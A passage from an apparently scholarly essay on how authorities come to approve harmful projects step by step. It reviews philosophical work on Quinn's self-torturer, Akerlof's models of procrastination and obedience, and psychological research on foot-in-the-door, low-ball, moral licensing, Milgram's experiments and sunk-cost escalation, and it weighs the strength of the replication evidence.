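Tenenbaum and Raffman looked for the fault in the pattern of choices. They called a project vague if success has no exact boundary and no single action is necessary for it. Someone writing a book has to type for many hours, but not at any particular hour. If she always finds something better to do, she fails, even though each hour off was reasonable. On this view, the self-torturer's project is to live mostly free of pain. It requires him not to go all the way, and it permits him to stop at a setting even when one more turn, considered alone, would be better. If he reaches 1,000, he has acted irrationally over the years, though not in any particular week.

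On this view, if a company challenges an authority to show what harm one more centimetre would do, the authority can refuse without showing any. But it may also approve, and it has the same choice at the tenth centimetre and the nine-hundredth. If it keeps putting off its refusal, only the series as a whole is at fault on this theory, and by then refusing may be useless. White judged the account incomplete.

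Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, distinguished between two ways of judging an option. A relational judgment compares it with another option, and these are the judgments that cycle. A categorial judgment places it in a class such as good, poor or terrible. Andreou argued that rational choice has to respect both, which explains why it can call for restraint when a series of attractive choices would be self-defeating. The authority should ask both whether step *n* improves on the step before and whether it would leave the valley in an acceptable state. But no single centimetre seems to turn an acceptable valley into a terrible one, which brings back the problem of the heap. *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (2024), a response to her book, examines whether categorial judgments can do what she needs them to do in Quinn's case.

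Portmore granted, for the sake of argument, that turning the dial is always the better option, but denied that the man must therefore turn it. He began with two familiar, conflicting views. Possibilists compare what the man could do, so they say he should turn the dial at 0, because he could go to 1 and stop, which is better than staying at 0. Actualists compare what he would in fact do, so they say he should stay at 0 if one turn would lead him all the way to 1,000.

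Working backwards from the last decision, as the authority did when it foresaw its own vote on the flooding, is an actualist method. Here it has the strange result that the man's choice at 0 depends on whether the dial has a setting he would never reach. Suppose he would accept a rise of up to 199 settings for the money but refuse a rise of 200 or more. He would stop at 800, because from any higher setting he would continue to 1,000. By the same reasoning he would stop at 600, 400, 200 and 0, so he would earn nothing. If the dial ended at 999, the stopping points would be 799, 599, 399 and 199, so he would turn it 199 times and leave with $1,990,000.

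Portmore rejected both views. He argued that people are responsible for their choices because they can respond properly to reasons, so it would make no sense to require something of them that they could do only by responding badly. For example, daily vitamins might lengthen life, and believing this might do someone good. But if the only way to reach the belief is to mistake a correlation for a cause, nobody ought to form it. Similarly, going from 300 to 301 might be better for the man even though he could do it only by misjudging his reasons. So the authority may accept that step *n* would be a slight improvement and still deny that it ought to approve that step. The principle alone, however, does not determine at which steps approving would be a misjudgment.

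Quinn, White, Elson, and Tenenbaum and Raffman all allow for accepting some early steps and refusing later ones, but none defends accepting every step while rejecting the result. They disagree about whether the fault lies in a particular step, a broken plan or the series as a whole.

### Small mistakes with a large total

Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, studied sequences in which every step is a small mistake. His example came from his own life. While he was living in India, his friend and fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz left a box of clothes with him to post to the United States. Akerlof thought sending it would take a full day. Each morning for more than eight months, he decided to send it the next morning, and he finally put it in another friend's shipment.

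In Akerlof's model of the delay, posting the box costs *c*, the value of a day's work, and Stiglitz's use of the clothes is worth *x* per day. On date *T* Akerlof can send the box for free. Today's other tasks always seem more pressing than those of any later day, so he overestimates the cost of posting the box today by a fraction δ. Posting it today seems to cost *c*(1 + δ), while posting it tomorrow seems to cost *c* + *x*, because Stiglitz loses a day's use. Akerlof therefore puts it off whenever δ*c* is greater than *x*. He makes the same comparison each morning and keeps putting it off until about date *T* − *c*/*x*, when the remaining use of the clothes is no longer worth a day's work and he decides to wait for the free shipment.

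An authority that dislikes refusing can fall into the same pattern. Suppose the company will ask a hundred times to raise the water, and each rise does a net harm of 3. Refusing does 100 of harm, in lawsuits and bad feeling, whenever it happens, but it ends the requests. The authority should therefore refuse the first one. Now suppose the authority gives a quarrel today 5 per cent more weight than a later one. Refusing today seems to do 105 of harm, while approving this request and refusing the next seems to do only 103. The authority approves, fully intending to refuse next time, and then repeats the comparison. After 66 approvals it drops even the intention, because the 34 remaining rises would do 102 of harm, less than the 103 from approving once more and then refusing. It ends up with 300 of harm, 3 at a time, instead of 100.

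The size of each request matters. If each rise did 6 of harm, the same authority would refuse at once, because waiting would seem to do 106 of harm. If each did 1.5, an extra weight of only 2 per cent would be enough to keep it approving. A company could therefore exploit this weakness by asking for very little at a time.

Most of the damage comes from the authority's false belief that it will refuse next time. Akerlof's procrastinators likewise do not foresee that they will delay again tomorrow. If the authority gave today's quarrel the same extra weight but could predict its own behaviour, it would accept one more rise to postpone the quarrel, but not two, so it would refuse by the second request at the latest.

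*Akerlof on Procrastination* (2025), a hostile blog commentary that reproduces long passages of the text, objects that Akerlof was right to wait because posting a parcel from India was slow and uncertain, and someone flying to America might have taken it. That would be a good reason to wait, but Akerlof wrote that he planned each morning to send the box the next day, which is not what someone waiting for a traveller would plan. The story is only one man's account of himself. It shows how such delay can arise but is not evidence of how often licensing bodies behave this way.

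In Akerlof's model of obedience, people notice how far an action departs from what they did before more than how bad it is in itself. They also find it unpleasant to disobey. A leader who chooses the size of the steps well can lead them to act against their real moral values, which is how Akerlof interpreted Stanley Milgram's experiments with electric shocks. In a simplified version, suppose disobeying causes a discomfort of 10, and each action causes discomfort equal to its distance from the last one. Followers would refuse an order to go straight from 0 to 300, but they would obey an order to go to 9, then one to go to 18, and the thirty-fourth such order would take them past 300. Fearon's holder also gave way in small steps, but each concession left it weaker. Akerlof's followers are as able to refuse the last order as the first, because only their point of comparison has changed.

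Akerlof thought the isolation Milgram arranged in the laboratory was common outside it, and one of his examples was Stalin's rise. The Bolsheviks had valued party discipline above almost everything, which was useful in a revolution. In Akerlof's account, the same loyalty later led tough revolutionaries to accept the end of open debate inside the party. Fear must explain some of their later obedience, so Stalin's rise is weaker evidence for the model than the parcel example. Akerlof's remedies included limiting how heavily people commit at the start, constantly giving them contrary information, and setting deadlines.

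Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, but Akerlof denied that this inference is safe in cases like these. The authority in the example approved all hundred rises, though by its own values it should have refused the first. A company would be wrong to cite the hundred permits as proof that the authority had wanted the water that high.

Stopping one step earlier would help in Akerlof's case but not in Quinn's. If the authority had refused the fiftieth request instead of the fifty-first, it would have been better off by 3. If the self-torturer had stopped at 50 instead of 51, he would have been $10,000 poorer and felt no different. Akerlof's total loss is the sum of many small ones, but on Quinn's assumptions there are none to add up. If Elson is right, the cases are more alike, because on his figures every turn after the tenth is a mistake, with losses that start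 at about 0.9 and grow. A court reviewing only the fiftieth permit would find a trifling error if the authority was procrastinating and none if it was in the self-torturer's position, so either way it would have little reason to strike the permit down.

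## Do people accept by degrees what they would refuse at once?

If the members of a licensing authority judge each request mainly against the one before, as people do in Akerlof's model of obedience, a company could get the valley flooded just by making its requests in the right order. Psychologists have tested similar ideas since the 1960s. In some experiments, they ask people for a small favour and later for a larger one. In others, they give people a chance to do something slightly wrong and then something worse, and compare them with people who are offered the worse option straight away. The experiments on favours show a real but modest effect, and the results on wrongdoing conflict.

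### Small requests before large ones

The foot-in-the-door effect is the tendency to grant a large request more readily after granting a small one. Freedman and Fraser (1966) named it in *Compliance Without Pressure*. In their first experiment, a man telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked eight questions about the soaps they used at home. Three days later he called again and asked if five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards and listing every household product. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of the 36 who heard only the large request.

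Two more groups helped to show what made the difference. In one, the caller asked whether the women would answer some questions but didn't go on to ask them, and 33 per cent later agreed to the visit. In the other, he only described his organisation, and 28 per cent agreed. A pleasant phone call seemed to have little effect unless the woman had also done the favour. But the groups were so small that 33, 28 and 22 per cent were only twelve, ten and eight women.

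The second experiment produced a much larger effect. A researcher asked householders to allow a "Drive Carefully" sign in their front garden, and showed them a photograph in which the large, badly lettered sign hid much of a house. Only 17 per cent of those who had received no earlier request agreed. About two weeks earlier, a different researcher had asked another group to display a three-inch sign about safe driving, and 76 per cent of this group agreed to the large sign. So did 47 per cent of those who had signed a petition to keep California beautiful, although the petition concerned a different subject and called for a different kind of act.

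Unlike in the dam example, the researchers could see how similar people answered the large request when they had not first been asked for a small favour. At least some of the householders who accepted the sign after the small favour would almost certainly have refused it otherwise.

Later studies usually found a much smaller effect. Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled fifteen years of experiments and found that nearly half showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. Dillard and colleagues (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the average correlation between getting the small request first and granting the large one at .17, even under the best conditions. If 30 per cent of people would grant a large request with no smaller one before it, a correlation of that size would raise the figure to about 44 per cent. That is a useful gain for a charity, but much smaller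 than the rise from 17 to 76 per cent that Freedman and Fraser found.

Dillard and colleagues found that the technique also needed a prosocial topic, meaning a request for help with something worthwhile. A request to supply a thirsty town with water might qualify, but a request to raise a water company's profits probably wouldn't. The effect depended on whether the researchers offered people an incentive for granting the first request, but not on how much time passed between the two requests, which is relevant to permits granted years apart.

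Burger (1999) reviewed the research and argued that several processes are at work, some of which oppose each other. The effect tends to be stronger if people actually carry out the first request, if someone tells them how helpful they are, or if the second request continues the first. It weakens if people learn that few others agreed. It can also reverse. In an experiment by Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), people who had just granted a small request were less likely than a comparison group to grant a larger one if the same person asked for it immediately. They may have felt that they had already done their share or noticed the tactic.

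The door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes an excessive request, is refused and then asks for less, works about as well as starting small. Dillard and colleagues put its average correlation at .15 and found that it worked only if the smaller request followed quickly. A company could therefore apply for an enormous dam, be rejected and return the next week with the dam it actually wanted. Since both orders help a little, the foot-in-the-door experiments are poor evidence that people are especially susceptible to requests that grow by degrees.

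### Agreeing before the price goes up

In staged projects, the request often stays the same while its terms get worse. Suppose the authority approves a dam, and the company then says that the rock is worse than expected and the wall must be thicker, uglier and closer to the village. Psychologists call a deliberate version of this the low-ball technique. Burger and Caputo (2015) give the example of a customer and a car salesperson who settle on a price. Soon afterward, the salesperson "discovers" that the owner would lose money at that price and says the car will cost $500 more. If the technique works, the customer is more likely to pay than if the salesperson had quoted the higher price at the start.

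Cialdini and colleagues (1978) tested this by inviting 63 psychology students to an experiment on thinking. They told 29 of the students at once that it began at seven in the morning, and 31 per cent agreed to come. They waited for the other 34 to decide before mentioning the time, and 56 per cent agreed. On the day, 53 per cent of the second group turned up, against 24 per cent of the first.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked students in a dormitory to display charity posters, which they would have to fetch from downstairs. Sixty per cent of those who agreed before they heard about the fetching put the posters up, compared with 20 per cent of those who knew from the start and 10 per cent of those who had first granted a smaller request. So the low-ball technique increased compliance and the foot-in-the-door technique did not. These groups were also small, but the result makes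 sense, because agreeing to a particular request creates a more specific commitment than agreeing to a similar one.

Burger and Caputo think three causes probably contribute, including commitment and self-presentation. The student may feel bound to the plan, or may not want to look unreliable to the person who asked. Burger and Petty (1981) found evidence that people feel an obligation to the person who asked. In their experiments, people were more willing to accept a more demanding request when it came from the person they had first said yes to, but not when it came from someone else. If the same holds in licensing, an authority might find it easier to refuse a redesigned dam after the company had changed its negotiator or new members had joined the authority.

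### Would a small yes change someone's mind?

A member of the authority who voted for a road might later approve the flooding because the first vote changed how she sees the dam or herself. Freedman and Fraser suspected that someone who signs a petition may start to see herself as a person who does such things. This would explain why a petition about California's beauty made people more willing to accept a sign about driving.

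The psychologist Daryl Bem generalized this idea in self-perception theory. He argued that people often infer their own attitudes much as an outsider would, from what they did and whether anything made them do it. A woman who helps without payment can conclude that she cares about the cause, but she learns little about herself if money explains why she helped. Dillard and colleagues' finding about incentives fits this theory and suggests that the effect might be weak in the valley, where the authority could believe it granted the road permit because the farmers wanted a road.

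Cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, instead holds that people feel discomfort when they notice that their thoughts or actions conflict, and often relieve it by changing their attitude. A member who dislikes the dam but has voted for its foundation could feel better by deciding that the dam isn't so bad. If she believes she had no choice, however, that excuses her vote and leaves her with less discomfort to relieve.

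The two theories describe different processes, but both predict that an act will change a person's attitude more if she did it freely. In the best-known test, researchers ask people to write an essay for a position they oppose, reminding some that they are free to decline and simply instructing the others to write. Earlier studies typically reported that the people reminded of their freedom moved further towards the position in the essay.

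Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, who had asked students opposed to a campus alcohol ban to write in its favour. With ten people in each group, that experiment found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, far larger than the pooled estimates of about 0.5 to 0.8 for such studies. In the replication, attitudes did not differ significantly between people who had a free choice and those who were simply given the instruction.

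Still, writing the essay seemed to affect people, because those who argued against their own view ended up less opposed to the position than those who wrote about something neutral, whether or not the researchers had stressed their freedom. They might have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, which requires neither discomfort nor any inference about what sort of person they are. Licensing officials do something similar when they draft the reasons for a permit. If the essay result carries over, an official whose chief tells her to write the case for the foundation might come to favour the dam a little more, even though she had no say in the decision.

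Defenders of dissonance theory replied that the test had not made the choice groups different enough. The people who simply received the instruction rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accepted this as a reason for caution, but pointed to nine earlier studies that had reported support for the theory even though the group with less choice had felt even freer. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that among people who wrote against their own view, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues answered that people with strong opinions might both feel less free while writing and change their attitudes less, which would produce the same pattern without any dissonance.

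They agreed that one failed test of one procedure can't disprove the theory. The earlier evidence may be the more serious problem. The earlier studies they list usually had 25 people or fewer in each condition, and none had registered its plan in advance. Studies that small often miss real effects and tend to overestimate the effects they do find.

The replication also did not directly test requests that grow, since nobody in it granted a small favour before a larger one. People might still behave as Freedman and Fraser found, even if neither theory correctly explains why. But the claim that officials will persuade themselves to like a dam because they voted freely for its foundation has much weaker support than the textbooks suggest.

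### Good deeds that excuse bad ones

A first good act can also make people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards, an effect called moral licensing. In the best-known experiment, Monin and Miller (2001) gave some participants the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. These participants then expressed more discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring decision than the comparison groups did. A large replication across many laboratories found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 in the original.

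*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) examines when good behaviour leads to more of the same and when it leads to licensing. Earlier reviews could not answer this because they included only studies whose authors predicted licensing, and so left out the foot-in-the-door experiments, where consistency is most common. The 2024 review pooled both kinds, with 217 effect sizes from 31,242 people.

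They found reliable consistency only in foot-in-the-door studies that asked for help, donations or similar prosocial acts. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, enough to raise agreement from, say, 30 per cent without the first request to about 49 per cent with it. Licensing was reliable only in studies where the second act was a bad one, such as cheating, and its average effect was 0.25. In a second analysis, of 132 effect sizes from 14,443 people who had first done something bad or recalled doing so, they found that people tended to make up for it if then given a chance to do good. They found no condition in which one bad act reliably led to another.

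The individual studies behind these averages conflict. In one experiment, writing about their own moral traits made people behave better afterwards. In another, the same task led people to give less to charity, but a different team repeated that experiment and found no effect. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that current theories can't readily explain the pattern. Kuper and Bott (2019) had reanalysed the earlier reviews of licensing and thought the true average effect might be close to zero after allowing for journals' preference for positive results.

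The pattern's implications for the dam depend on how the members see their earlier votes. If they think of the road as a favour to the farmers, the research on helpful requests suggests they may be a little readier to do the region another favour. If they think of the foundation as a wrong they have already done the valley, these experiments give no good reason to expect them to add to it, and they might even want to make amends. Licensing could also make the last approval easier if the earlier ones came with strict conditions. Suppose the authority had forced the company to reroute the road around an orchard, and its members were proud of this. They might then feel they had done their duty to the valley and could approve the flooding.

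### Milgram's shocks

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the usual example of people coming to do something terrible by small steps. The participants thought they were helping with research on memory. Whenever a man in another room gave a wrong answer, they had to give him an electric shock, using a row of thirty switches that went from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The shocks were fake, and the man was an accomplice. In one version, 26 of the 40 participants reached the last switch, two steps beyond a label reading "Danger: severe shock" (Smith, 2017, *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing*).

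Milgram also described the procedure to 110 other people, including psychiatrists and students, and asked where they would stop. All of them said they would stop before the end. Their answers resemble an outright refusal, but people may overrate their own courage when they only imagine being in the laboratory.

The small steps in Milgram's procedure seem an obvious explanation for why people gave severe shocks, but his experiment can't show how much they mattered, because everyone went through them. Someone who has just given 135 volts has little reason to object to 150, and little more to object to 165. Grzyb and Doliński, in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, call this "multiple foot-in-the-door", since each shock is a slightly larger request than the one before. They also wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated it empirically. In the 1980s, the psychologist Steven Gilbert asked how many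 people would have given a severe shock if Milgram had asked for it immediately. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the experimenter, who told people that they had to go on.

Refusals also clustered at particular points, which is evidence against a smooth slide into obedience. In the version where the victim said nothing, he pounded on the wall at 300 volts. All 40 participants went at least that far, and the 14 who refused to finish all stopped between 300 and 375 volts. In other versions, he demanded to be let out at 150 volts. Packer (2008) reanalysed eight of Milgram's experiments and found that refusal was most likely at 150 volts, and that the victim's growing cries of pain afterwards had no similar effect. Each switch raised the voltage by the same amount, but at 150 volts the participants learned that the man no longer agreed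 to take part.

A member of the authority could have a similar moment when the villagers formally refuse to leave. If she judged each permit only by how far it went beyond the last, she would probably not notice that anything had changed. Many of Milgram's participants did notice, but in one version of his experiment 33 of the 40 went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 continued to the end. People who ignore the clearest reason to stop may find it hard to stop for a weaker one later. Or the 33 may have been more obedient than the other seven and would have continued anyway. Milgram's figures don't show which explanation is right.

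Recent versions have not resolved this, partly because researchers no longer think it ethical to take people up to 450 volts. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology described a Polish replication with 40 men and 40 women, 90 per cent of whom went as far as the last of the machine's ten buttons. At 15 volts per step, that is 150 volts, so the experiment ended where refusals had usually begun in Milgram's. Its 90 per cent is therefore not comparable with his 26 out of 40. The replication shows that most people will still obey the early orders, but it does not show what they would do after the victim had asked to stop.

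### Does wrongdoing grow by degrees?

To isolate the effect of gradual change, researchers have to compare people who reach a similar point in steps with people who reach it all at once. Gino and Bazerman (2009) did this in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, with participants acting as auditors. In each round, another person estimated how much money was in a jar of coins, and the participant approved or rejected the estimate. In one condition the estimates rose gradually over many rounds until they were far too high, and in the other they jumped suddenly to a similar level. Gino and Bazerman reported that participants were more likely to approve the inflated estimates when the increase was gradual.

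This is one of the few designs in which people judge somebody else's conduct, as a licensing authority does, but there is reason to be careful with it. In 2023 Data Colada, a blog on which three researchers check published data, reported signs of tampering in four other papers by Francesca Gino. Harvard found that she had committed misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025, though she denies falsifying anything. The auditing paper was not among the four, but that does not prove its data are sound, and it would be unwise to rely on it heavily unless independent teams find the same thing.

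Welsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, found a similar pattern when the participants were the ones doing wrong. They paid people for the number of problems they claimed to have solved over several rounds. People cheated more when the reward for cheating grew gradually than when it jumped. The researchers thought each small lie had given people practice at excusing themselves, which psychologists call moral disengagement. This effect was weaker when the researchers had first put people in a cautious frame of mind, more attentive to their duties and to possible mistakes.

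Köbis and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to offer a severe bribe when they could do so immediately than when the chance came only after they had engaged in minor corruption. In the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, participants competed for a contract and could bribe the official who awarded it. The researchers kept the payoffs constant, and differences in how people judged the bribes did not explain the result. A single large bribe may be easier to excuse than a series because people have to overcome their conscience only once and can call it an exception.

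The experiments differ in ways that might explain their conflicting results. Welsh's participants lied privately about their own scores, and the temptation grew over time. Köbis's had to corrupt another person, and the same prize was available in both conditions. Gradual steps may matter more for an act that is easy to blur, such as overstating a score, than for one that everyone recognises as bribery. This is only a guess, because no experiment has varied it directly. Ferguson and colleagues did not find that bad acts reliably lead to more bad acts, which fits Köbis's results better than Welsh's. But many of the studies they pooled followed one bad act with a quite different temptation, rather than with a gradual escalation of the same act.

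Standards can also shift without any growing temptation. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to act as an ethics committee and decide which scientific studies to allow. When the researchers made clearly unethical proposals rarer, participants began to reject doubtful ones they would earlier have approved. They seemed to judge each proposal partly by the others they had recently seen, much as Akerlof's model assumes. An authority that has recently reviewed many destructive projects might become more lenient for the same reason, though the experiment tested only what happens when unethical proposals become rarer.

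### From the laboratory to a permit

Officials deciding on a dam know what is coming, unlike the Palo Alto householders, who took the three-inch sign with no idea that someone would come back with a huge one. That knowledge could protect the officials, since people may resist a tactic they can see. It could also make them more likely to approve the dam, if they feel that by granting the survey they have already half-agreed to the rest. The foot-in-the-door experiments can't show which is more likely, because the technique depends on hiding the second request. When costs rise unexpectedly, a real licence more closely resembles a low-ball, in which people agree to something before learning its full price.

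The official also has a legal duty to apply certain tests and usually to give reasons, and the company, the villagers or a court can challenge them. A householder who says yes to a stranger may simply be doing a favour out of politeness, and all she risks is a bad view from the window. People with more at stake may think harder, which would reduce the effect. They may also have more reason to stay consistent than the women in Palo Alto who were asked about soap, because their votes are on record and a court or a newspaper can compare them.

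Even a modest effect on individuals could change the decision of a committee that votes by majority. Suppose an authority has nine members, each with a 30 per cent chance of approving the flooding without any earlier requests. If they vote independently, a majority will approve it about one time in ten. If the earlier permits raise each member's chance to 49 per cent, as Ferguson and colleagues' average for helpful requests would imply, a majority will approve it nearly half the time. Real members influence each other's votes, so the increase would probably be smaller. There is also no evidence that permits influence officials as strongly as charitable appeals influence the public.

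Better evidence could come from the authorities themselves. Because members retire and are replaced, many final votes include some people who took part in the earlier approvals and some who did not. If the experiments on consistency carry over, the veterans should approve the last step more often than newcomers who read the same file. Other differences between the groups would need ruling out, since a government that wants the dam may appoint people who want it too, and veterans may know things about the project that the file leaves out. But a gap that remained after those checks would show that officials' own earlier approvals affect their votes. If there were no gap, and the whole authority still voted for a dam that it would once have rejected, the more likely explanation would be that the dam was already partly built.

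## Why do approved projects become harder to stop?

A half-built dam can be hard to stop because the remaining work may be worth more than it will cost, which is a good reason to continue. People may also want to carry on because so much has already gone in, which is a bad reason. Psychologists call this second motive the sunk cost effect. Escalation of commitment means responding to bad news by putting in still more because of what has already been put in. In the dam example, the authority was right to approve a last stage that cost 50 for a benefit of 70. Approving it after the benefit fell to 45, so as not to waste the foundation, would have been escalation.

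Approved projects can become harder to stop because people treat money already spent as a reason to continue. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a 1981 debate about the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, whose funding was under review in Congress. Senator Denton said that ending a project with $1.1 billion already in it would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". That money was gone whatever Congress decided. Arkes and Blumer accepted that the senator may have had other motives, but found it telling that he thought this argument would persuade people.

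### Responsibility for the first decision

Research on escalation began with a role-playing exercise. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students made investment decisions for a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million. Others learned that a different executive had already chosen. The students then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or declined further while the other did the opposite. They then divided another $20 million between the two, and Staw measured how much went to the division funded first.

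In Staw's experiment, students gave the most money to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had failed. Having made the first choice and seeing bad results each raised the allocation by about half a standard deviation. Someone looking only for the better investment would normally give less to a division that had done badly, regardless of who had picked it. Staw attributed the students' behavior to self-justification, meaning that people put in more money to avoid admitting that their first choice was a mistake.

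Later attempts to repeat the experiment have been less successful. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), used Staw's materials with 365 Polish speakers. Their participants gave more to whichever division had done well, and who had made the first choice made no detectable difference. However, they left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues thought this step confounded the test, since explaining a choice also helps people remember the information behind it. But writing a justification could also plausibly make people attached to a choice, and officials who grant permits usually have to write one.

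In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) followed the original procedure more closely, with 400 people recruited online. The table shows how much of the $20 million people gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment, in millions of dollars.

| Results since the first investment | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
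|---|---|---|
| Good | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Bad | 8.41 | 6.99 |

The researchers described these findings as partial support for Staw. As in his experiment, people gave more money to a division they had chosen than to one they had inherited. But bad results lowered the allocation in both cases, whereas in his experiment they had raised it. People who had chosen a failing division gave it less than half of the new money. These figures suggest that people don't reward their own failures, though they may be slower than a newcomer to withdraw support.

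Even that slowness has an innocent explanation. Someone who picked consumer products presumably thought they had better prospects, and may still think so after five bad years. Someone who inherited the choice never had that opinion. The extra $1.4 million might therefore come from an honest belief in consumer products rather than a wish to save face. The same problem arises in a licensing authority, where the members who voted for the foundation probably liked the dam to begin with.

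FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the failed Polish replication and a 2022 study with mixed results. Białek and colleagues also mention earlier attempts that found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in marketing, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. Staw's result is therefore a weak basis for assuming that anyone who approved a project's first permit will push for its final one.

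### The radar-blank plane

Arkes and Blumer asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 per cent complete, another firm began selling a plane that radar couldn't detect either, and that was much faster and more economical. Forty-one of the students said the company should spend the last tenth of the money to finish its plane. A second group of 60 read that the company had not yet spent anything on such a plane, but an employee had suggested developing one with the last $1 million of the research budget. The rival plane was already on sale in this version too, and only 10 said the company should go ahead.

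Arkes and Blumer asked a third group about starting a plane for $10 million, because one that cost $1 million might sound cheap and inferior. Again 10 of 60 agreed. In the first comparison, both groups would spend $1 million, but on what may look like very different planes. In the second, the planes are alike, but finishing one would cost $1 million and starting one would cost $10 million. A student who thought the finished plane might bring in $3 million could reasonably complete it but refuse to start it, just as the authority could flood the valley and wish it had never begun. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 85 and 17 per cent, because the rival plane was better in every way that the question mentioned.

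"The Psychology of Sunk Cost" reports an experiment in which people buying season tickets to a university theatre were randomly charged the full price of $15 or given $2 or $7 off. Everyone had already paid and could expect the same plays, so only the sunk cost differed. Over the first five plays, customers who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. But each group had fewer than twenty people, the difference only just passed a lenient statistical test, and the groups did not differ reliably over the last five plays.

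Some of Arkes and Blumer's other evidence is less convincing than it looks. They asked 61 students to imagine having bought two ski trips for the same weekend, a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. More than half chose Michigan. To see whether the preference for Michigan would weaken when people had paid for neither trip, Arkes and Blumer asked others to choose between the same trips as free prizes. Just over half still chose Michigan, and Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion. The students may simply have assumed that a $100 trip must be better, which would not be a sunk cost effect.

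*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 98 measurements of the sunk-cost effect from studies published since 1976 and concluded that the effect is real. It separated decisions about using something already paid for, like a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. The effect weakened over time in the first kind of decision. Permitting the last stage of a dam is the second kind, so the years between permits can't be relied on to remove the effect.

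They also found that students and younger people were more susceptible, which matters because so many of the experiments used students. Training in economics did not reliably help. Arkes and Blumer had found the same when an economics professor gave the ski question to students who had covered sunk costs that term. About a third chose the expensive trip, much like the psychology students.

The results of individual studies in the review conflict. In Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues sold households a water purifier at different prices and found no sign that those who had paid more used it more. In a computer game where players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, most ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. Roth and colleagues treat sunk cost as only one driver of escalation, citing *Cleaning up the big muddy*, a broader 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and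 others.

When people make real choices, the sunk cost effect often appears in a minority of them. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, let participants earn a lottery by working and then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse lottery. People's general tendency to value what they own explained about a third of these choices, and the rest were consistent with the sunk cost effect.

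### Money spent and work completed

In the question about the plane, the students who had spent most of the money had also done most of the work. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and completion separately in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*. In their first experiment, 582 business students read about a company developing a material to protect submarines from sonar. The company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million of a $10 million budget, and the project was 10, 50 or 90 per cent complete. Some students got no figure for one or both. Each student then gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would authorise the next $1 million.

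The average answer rose from 60 when the project was 10 per cent complete to 72 when it was 90 per cent complete. Money already spent had no reliable effect. News of a competitor had the largest effect. Students gave an average of 77 if the rival product was worse than theirs and 54 if it was better. Completion had about the same effect in both cases.

The second experiment went back to the plane, with 226 students. This time, whenever the question mentioned a budget, $9 million of it was left, so that a nearly empty budget couldn't be mistaken for a large sunk cost. The average probabilities were these:

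| Already spent | 10% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40 | 59 |
| $9 million | 39 | 58 |

Being closer to completion added about 19 points, while the money already spent had no effect. In *Too Close to Quit*, Garland and Conlon (1998) reported the same pattern among experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They suspect that as the work advances, people who set out to make a profit come to want mainly to finish.

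Conlon and Garland thought that favouring a project because it was nearly finished was no more rational than honouring sunk costs. But a project nearer completion usually needs less additional money to produce the same result, and a sensible investor should take that into account. If the students ignored past spending and considered how little work remained, they were doing roughly what an economist would advise.

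The left-hand column of the table suggests that the students weren't calculating so carefully. At the same rate of spending, a company that has spent $9 million to complete a tenth of a project can expect to spend another $81 million, while one that has spent $1 million to get as far can expect to spend only $9 million more. The first company should be much readier to stop, yet the students were almost equally willing to continue both projects. Perhaps they considered only the percentage completed, or perhaps the $9 million already spent encouraged them to continue and offset the alarm it should have caused. Conlon and Garland acknowledged that spending so much for so little progress would suggest woeful mismanagement and that a real firm might have stopped the project long before. To find out whether completion is a bias, researchers would need to compare projects with the same remaining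 cost and expected return that differed only in how much was already done.

If money spent were what influenced the authority, an expensive foundation would make the dam harder to refuse, even if the company had hardly begun building. If completion matters more, the company would do better to describe the dam as nine-tenths finished. That could be true of the concrete even though the flooding, which is the irreversible part, hasn't started.

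### Why people carry on

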